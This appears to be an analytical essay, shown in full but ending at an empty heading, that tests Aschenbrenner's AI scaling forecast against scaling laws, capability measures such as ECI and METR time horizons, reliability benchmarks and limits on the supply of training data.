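Increasing the compute budget from GPT-2's size to GPT-4's, by less than four orders of magnitude (OOMs), lowers the loss by 0.36 with the original constants or 0.30 with the corrected ones. The next five OOMs lower it by only 0.11 or 0.07. These figures leave out better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner counts as extra OOMs in both jumps. If each jump is five OOMs of effective compute, the second reduction in loss is 17% as large as the first (0.70⁵) with the original constants, or 13% with the corrected ones.

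The last row also assumes 2 to 9 quadrillion tokens of fresh text. Its reducible loss is smaller than the standard error of E, so we cannot tell from the fit how much room for improvement would remain at that scale.

### The objection from diminishing returns

The objection is that each tenfold increase in compute yields a smaller absolute gain than the last. With the original constants, five successive tenfold increases from the GPT-4-sized budget lower the loss by 0.039, 0.027, 0.019, 0.013 and 0.009.

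Under the steady-progress assumption, every OOM adds the same amount of ability. This is false if ability rises in proportion to the fall in loss, but it fits the scaling law exactly if ability rises by a fixed amount whenever the reducible loss falls by 30%. The formula cannot settle which is right, because it contains no measure of ability. Kaplan and colleagues leaned toward the second view. They suggested that reducible loss would be a more meaningful measure than total loss, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant improvement.

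The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for pessimism in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, or 1/20, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling" and points out that people would normally expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, which is roughly the increase between successive GPT models.

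The million-fold figure depends on using total loss, much of which no model can remove. Halving only the reducible part takes far less compute, but still about 90 times more than before with the original Chinchilla constants and about 50 times more with the corrected ones. By that measure, the increase in compute at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 was large enough to roughly halve the reducible loss. For total loss, however, Ord is right that the Chinchilla results look even worse than Kaplan's, since no amount of compute could take the loss from 2 to 1.

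Ord adds that better algorithms do not solve the problem. If researchers make training three times as efficient, every level of performance takes a third of the compute, but the next improvement still requires the same multiple of compute. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues mostly support him. The exception is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, after which each tenfold increase in compute removed 19% of the reducible loss instead of 14%. Another new design could also raise this percentage, though such changes have been rare.

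### Why progress can look steady anyway

Ord's answer to the paradox is that progress can be impressive over time even if it is poor relative to the resources used. Compute has grown exponentially, which can cancel out diminishing returns. He reproduces OpenAI's charts for o1, in which accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rises by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of compute. A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year would then see about the same gain in score every year.

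Exponential growth in compute only partly offsets diminishing returns in loss. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the reducible loss falls by 30% a year, but each year's drop is smaller in absolute terms than the last. Whether users would notice this slowdown depends on how ability relates to loss.

The objection is stronger when compute grows more slowly. If flat investment cut the growth of effective compute to about half an OOM a year, the reducible loss would fall by about 17% a year instead of 30%. If companies instead added a fixed amount each year, equal to a tenth of today's compute, the next OOM would take 90 years.

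Ord thinks that scaling's early supporters, such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, were impressed because there was so much room to increase spending. A large company could afford even a model that needed thousands of times more resources than the largest experiment at the time, and the model could be worth the price if it replaced much of human labor. Ord also notes that revenue may grow much faster than technical scores, which would help pay for the next model. Spending now has less room to grow, since a $1 trillion training run would be less than three and a half orders of magnitude more expensive than Grok 4's.

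### The fit to MMLU-Pro

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, applies the objection to test scores. He fits an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute for MMLU-Pro, a newer version of MMLU. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. He concludes that another tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that scale alone no longer leads to AGI.

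The figure of 1 to 2 points applies to the flat end of the curve. Shukla's own estimates are about 12 points per order of magnitude at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

The curve has little support. Shukla anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which come from different companies and differ in much more than compute. Two points cannot show whether a curve has the right shape. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla paper that is the exponent for model size. The compute exponent is 0.155, far outside the 25% margin he allowed. A smaller exponent would probably make the curve approach its ceiling more slowly, leaving more of the gains for larger models.

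Even a perfectly fitted curve of scores would flatten, because no model can score above 100%. Going from 50% to 75% and going from 90% to 95% both halve a model's errors, but the first adds 25 points and the second only five. On Shukla's figures, the step from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times more compute. By the original Chinchilla formula, that much compute would remove only about 23% of the reducible loss, so on his figures test errors are falling faster than the loss.

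When models reach the ceiling of a benchmark, researchers usually switch to a harder one. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale with no fixed maximum. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. That is hard to reconcile with a general stall at the level of the 2025 models, although the index measures progress over time, and much of the speedup may have come from new training methods rather than scaling.

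An older forecast failed in a similar way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described an extrapolation in which a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. The record was already above 90% because people had found better ways to use existing models.

### How far to trust an extrapolation

Scaling laws work best when a company plans a single training run and changes only the scale. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That extrapolation spans at least four orders of magnitude, close to the five in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

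Public scaling-law fits are less reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight bend in their data, so a line fitted to the smallest runs gives different predictions from a line fitted to the largest. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several sets of training runs. On one set, the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, with a slope that can differ from one range to another.

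A good fit to the existing data does not determine the forecast either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute required to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. That is 1.1 to 2.2 OOMs, or one to two years at Aschenbrenner's rate, after an extrapolation of only 2.5 OOMs. Part of the difference came from imperfect fitting, which better software can reduce, but two nearly optimal fits in an artificial example still differed by a factor of 75.

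The two sets of Chinchilla constants show the same problem. Their predicted losses differ by 0.02 at the GPT-2-sized budget, which is close to the budgets of the runs used to fit them, and by 0.11 at the largest budget in the table. That larger gap is as big as the total improvement the original constants predict from the last five orders of magnitude of compute.

A scaling law also applies to one training recipe and one kind of data, so no fit to models trained on the public text of 2019 could have predicted the gains that Patel and Han found from newer data. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and it contains an even sharper change. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Under a single scaling law with steady growth in compute, the yearly falls would shrink.

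These laws do not capture gains made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who was first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

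## How ability is measured, and what a straight line means

Scaling laws predict a model's error, but Aschenbrenner wants to predict its ability, so his chart has two vertical axes. The left axis shows effective compute. The right axis labels GPT-2 as "preschooler" level, GPT-3 as "elementary schooler" and GPT-4 as "smart high schooler", and he places an automated AI researcher about as far above GPT-4 as GPT-2 is below it. The line is straight when compute is measured in orders of magnitude, and ability appears to follow the same line only because of where he put the labels.

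### The schoolchild scale

A day after the essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AGI by 2027?* that GPT-4 was not equivalent to a smart high-schooler. He wrote that it did some things better and some worse, and "very few reliably". He pointed out that high-schoolers work as lifeguards and in grocery stores, and that some enter science fairs with original ideas. Marcus also called the link between the two axes arbitrary and said it "presupposes its own conclusion".

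The lifeguard example doesn't affect Aschenbrenner's forecast, which is about work that people do at a computer. The complaint about the second axis is harder to answer, because the data don't establish the distance from preschooler to elementary schooler, or show that it equals the distance from high-schooler to researcher. Models also acquire abilities in a different order from children. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, which no preschooler does, but could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do. GPT-4 passed a bar exam but did badly in programming contests. A model's equivalent school year therefore depends on which tests are included in the average.

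Marcus added that he could not think of any measure on which a 2024 model was as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of the best models of 2020. Checking this requires a test that works for both weak and strong models, which few ordinary tests do.

### From loss to test scores

Pretraining loss covers the whole range, but it is an average over all kinds of text, and a smooth fall in the average can hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones.

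Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers grade the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, all equally hard, and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. Then:

chance of a correct answer = (chance of a correct token)¹⁰ = e^(−10 × loss per token)

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
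|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss halves at every step. Someone who tested the first two models on 50 questions would probably find little or no ability, and would be surprised by the last three. When Schaeffer and colleagues regraded GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the improvement became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two metrics that give no credit for a near miss.

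This explains many of the jumps, which still matter because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. But it doesn't explain all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the same data and found that scores on some tests were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they switched to metrics that give partial credit.

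Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast. In a second paper, in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these scores depend on the probability a model gives to each of the wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong answers do not follow a neat trend. Forecasts of test scores therefore work best with a carefully chosen measure. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but excluded the hardest problems.

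### Tests that fill up

The simplest measure of ability is the score on one benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who has built several benchmarks, explains that new ones start out too hard for the models. Developers then improve the models until the score reaches 100% or a somewhat lower "noise ceiling" set by mistakes in the questions. At that point the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates good models from better ones.

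MMLU has reached that point. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, cite scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for writing a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. Rein helped write GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, and in September 2025 he described it as mostly saturated.

FrontierMath took only a little longer to saturate. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

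A single benchmark therefore covers a year or two of progress, while Aschenbrenner's extrapolation covers more than eight years. Rein says that before researchers had scales that covered more progress, they could only compare the easy tests of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judge intuitively how much harder the later ones were.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins about 50 benchmarks into one scale for about 200 models. It grew out of the benchmark-stitching method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, which assumes that every score follows one formula:

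score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Since each benchmark overlaps with some others, Epoch AI can place GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

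The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Under an earlier convention, GPT-5 scored 2.7 (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). A score of 165 therefore does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. That record is 24 points above GPT-5's score from 15 months earlier, a rise of about 19 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report that also found a speedup, with Anthropic's progress on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

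The index measures only what its benchmarks test, and many of the newer ones test mathematics and programming. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. By early 2026 METR was using about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick which of several files probably contains a password. In one of the longest, which takes an engineer about eight hours,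 it has to repair a partly scrambled neural network.

METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. Where nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

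METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can run by itself, and that models usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance on every task near that length. It always solved about a third of them and always failed another third.

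The first estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was that the horizon doubles about every seven months. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a larger set of tasks and got a similar long-run figure, 196 days. Estimates over shorter periods show faster growth. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* puts the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months (210 days), and by a factor of 6.5 if it doubles every 135 days.

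The tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the newest models' ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or two years of progress at the original rate. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

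METR (2026) tested in March how much such results depend on the analysis. Oddly, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12 if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

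The growth rate is much more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which has not been tested.

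METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and conclude that abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one evaluation, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

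### One set of models, three shapes

Suppose a company releases four models, A to D, a year apart. Their horizons are invented, and β is 1 for all of them. The last column gives each model's chance of success on a task that takes a person two hours. With β at 1, METR's formula for that chance simplifies to *h* / (*h* + 2).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Doublings since model A | Success on two-hour tasks |
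|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 0 | 11% |
| B | 1 hour | 2 | 33% |
| C | 4 hours | 4 | 67% |
| D | 16 hours | 6 | 89% |

Measured in hours, progress accelerates, with yearly gains of 0.75, 3 and 12 hours. Measured in doublings, it is steady. On the two-hour tasks, it speeds up and then slows down, with gains of 22, 33 and 22 percentage points. A writer could cite the same four models as evidence of a takeoff, a steady trend or a plateau.

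Real data show the same effect. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. Measured in minutes, that gain is larger than all earlier progress combined, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings. He also finds that the share of METR's tasks a model completes rises by about six percentage points with each doubling, so the exponential trend becomes a nearly straight line when progress is measured by that share.

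### Are the intervals equal?

A thermometer has equal intervals, meaning that each additional degree represents about the same amount of extra heat for a given quantity of water. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property, so each can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

The ECI's formula produces distances between models, but those distances depend on the assumed curve σ. Epoch AI could choose another S-shaped curve that fits the scores about as well, and the distances would change. If each benchmark has its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

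Hours are a natural unit of time, but they don't measure a task's difficulty in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the horizon was two hours in September 2025 and had been doubling every seven months, it rose from 2 to 30 minutes between about spring 2022 and summer 2024. Models therefore improved less in that period than the chart suggests, and more afterward.

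The assumption of steady progress has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit of ability, because the same history can look steady, accelerating or slowing depending on the unit.

Several measures together can still be informative. Stretching an axis smoothly can bend a line but cannot create a sudden corner, so if measures built from different tests all turn upward at the same date, the cause is probably in the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked which best predicted later results. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all sped up, which Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, followed a single straight line.

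Lewis doubts that the three agreeing measures are independent. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and he suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. Steady progress would then appear to speed up at the join, which is about where the time-horizon trend bends. The ECI added many new benchmarks from 2024 on, and on average these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML has no such join and shows no bend. He concedes that this is far from conclusive, and Epoch AI offers other explanations for the missing bend. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. On balance, the agreement is decent evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, but weak evidence about how much. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped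 up on work whose answers are harder to check.

A straight line can also be useful without equal intervals if the forecast stays in the chart's units. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is 14 months at one doubling every four months, or two years at one every seven. Someone can test that forecast without knowing what a doubling means for intelligence.

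Forecasts become less reliable when they use the result to predict what AI can do in a job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by 20 months to three years without changing the slope. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow, but his comparison of growth at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026.

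Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative, because people care about them directly. The Remote Labor Index, which scores AI agents on real freelance projects, is a step toward such measures. But what a company earns from a model depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, as well as on the model's ability.

### Best performance and reliable performance

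Most of these measures reward a model for what it can do on a good attempt, while Marcus's remark that GPT-4 did very few things reliably is about consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests consistency with 544 prompts that are easy for people. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

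The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and compared two scores. The generous score measures whether a model can succeed in a family at least once over repeated attempts. The strict score measures whether it succeeds consistently, across both the attempts and the variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They got 100% on the generous score but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The best of them reached 92.4% on the strict score, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Small error rates compound, as they do in a ten-token sum. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

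The choice of score matters even more for comparing models. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the generous score, which reflects best performance, ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict score, which reflects reliable performance, ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A chart of the generous score alone would therefore show almost none of the difference in reliability between these models.

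The absolute failure rates are less informative, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, and everyday easy questions would produce fewer errors. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. A researcher who works mainly with text and code might therefore see fewer errors.

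Reliability still matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast, because a remote worker has to complete many steps in a row without someone checking each one. METR's main figure is based on a 50% success rate. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to a few faulty tasks.

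## The supply of training data

The scaling laws assume that each larger model gets more text. If the supply of text stops growing, the B/D^β term of the error in the Chinchilla formula stops shrinking, no matter how much compute a company adds. Aschenbrenner named this data wall as one way his forecast could fail. How soon a company reaches it depends on how much text larger training runs need and how much exists.

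### How much text a larger run needs

Balanced training uses about 20 tokens for each parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this into the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND gives:

D = √(20C/6)

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI study, forecast the demand for text using a formula in which tokens rise with the square root of compute. By this formula, 100 times more compute needs ten times more text, and five orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute needs √100,000, or about 316, times more.

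Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the largest version took somewhat more compute than GPT-4. A balanced run five OOMs larger would need:

15 trillion × 316 ≈ 4,700 trillion tokens

Aschenbrenner's forecast needs less than that, because only two or three of his five OOMs are training compute. The rest is algorithmic efficiency, which does not by itself require more text. Two or three OOMs of compute require 10 to 32 times as much text, or 150 to 470 trillion tokens when starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion.

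Companies often "overtrain" models, using more text than the balanced recipe requires, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about ten times as many tokens per parameter as in the recipe. For a fixed amount of compute, overtraining tenfold increases the text needed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

### The stock of human text

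Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines can find, from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion.

| Source | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
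|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | No interval |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | No interval |

Much of the text on the web is spam or duplication. Villalobos and colleagues judged that a company could train on 10% to 40% of the deduplicated web text without hurting the model much, and that repeating this text could have the effect of three to five times as much data. Epoch AI estimates the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. If datasets kept growing as they had, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027, and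 100-fold to 2025.

These dates come from a 2024 revision. The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. They also found that models could be trained repeatedly on the same text with little loss in performance, which added another factor of two to five. The revision moved the estimated date by four years, and it could change again.

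As of late 2026, the forecast range has begun, but how close companies are to exhausting the stock depends on how much they overtrain their models. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that went into balanced pretraining, it would need 41 trillion tokens, well below the effective stock. Tenfold overtraining would raise this to 130 trillion, and 100-fold to 410 trillion, which is more than the central estimate of the stock. Patel and Han write that leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times, so some companies may already be close to the limit.

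The published sizes of training sets have recently grown more slowly than the long-run trend. Epoch AI measured long-run growth in language datasets at 3.7-fold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues at 2.4-fold. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, which was released in February 2026. GLM-5's training set is less than twice the size of Llama 3's from about two years earlier. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it almost six times as large. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 are Chinese models with published weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use far more data.

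Other sources of human text would help only a little. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, but using that text would violate users' privacy, and rival companies control it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the bottleneck by only a year and a half. Paying people to write would be even less practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

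### Larger models on the same text

A company that ran out of text could still make progress for a while by enlarging its model. In the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model removes the size term, A/N^α, and leaves the data term unchanged. The two terms are nearly equal at the best balance of model size and data, so this removes about half of the reducible loss. Balanced scaling would need 50 to 56 times more compute to achieve the same reduction, depending on which set of constants is right. That is about 1.7 OOMs, close to Epoch AI's estimate that such "undertraining" is worth up to two. This gain is an upper limit because it assumes an infinitely large model, and approaching it would be expensive because very large models also cost more to run.

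### What repetition buys

A company can also train on the same text several times. To measure how much this helps, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). The models had from 10 million to about 9 billion parameters, and some trained for as many as 1,500 passes, or epochs, over their data. In one set of experiments, the researchers fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In another, they fixed the compute and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats.

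The largest model lost very little. With 8.7 billion parameters, it made either one pass through 178 billion tokens or four passes through 44 billion. Its loss was only 0.5% higher with the repeated data. To describe all the runs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula.

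| Passes | Worth this many times the distinct text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner summarizes this research as finding that after 16 epochs, or passes through the data, "returns diminish extremely fast to nil". That is close to the paper's wording, but it leaves out the more useful result, that the first four passes are almost as good as fresh text. It also makes the drop sound sharper than it is in the paper's formula, where returns decline from the second pass onward and the 16th pass is still worth more than a third of a fresh one.

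However, the formula overestimates the value of very heavy repetition. It assumes that another pass never does harm, but some of the models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that with a fixed amount of text, larger models should make fewer passes. Repeating only part of the data can be worse than repeating all of it, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found in models of up to 344 million parameters.

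Muennighoff and colleagues also tried filling the gap with computer code, and found that up to half of the training data could be Python before scores on ordinary language tasks fell. Doubling the data with code and then making four passes gives eight times as many useful tokens, enough for a balanced run with 64 times the compute. But most companies already train on code, and Epoch AI's effective stock already includes repetition, so a forecaster cannot multiply that stock by the full eight.

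### Scarce text and plentiful compute

Compute for pretraining has grown about fourfold a year, while the web grows by about 3% a year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how good a model they could train on a fixed amount of text, 200 million tokens, with unlimited compute. With standard methods, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the models worse, because the models memorized the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

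Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. The second was ensembling, or training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would bring the loss down to 3.27.

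Combining larger models with larger ensembles gave the best result. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited compute. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

A 5.17-fold gain in data would support a balanced training run about 27 times larger, or 1.4 OOMs. But the experiments used only about 1/75,000 as much text as Llama 3's training did, so applying their results to a leading model is a long extrapolation. They do show that the standard recipe wastes text, which is unsurprising because researchers developed it when compute was the scarce resource.

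### Filtering less

Developers usually throw away most web text before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this still makes sense when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed.

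Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training did best on the unfiltered sample. A large enough model seems able to learn from poor text without the poor text interfering with what it learns from the rest. Even documents whose words the researchers had shuffled usually helped, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

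The usable share of the web therefore rises with compute, whereas estimates of the data stock assume it is fixed at 10% to 40%. But for a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that no filtering becomes the best choice only at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's compute and five times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Until then, companies will probably loosen their filters rather than drop them. The result also supports Patel and Han's doubt that better data matters as much for the largest models.

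### Synthetic data

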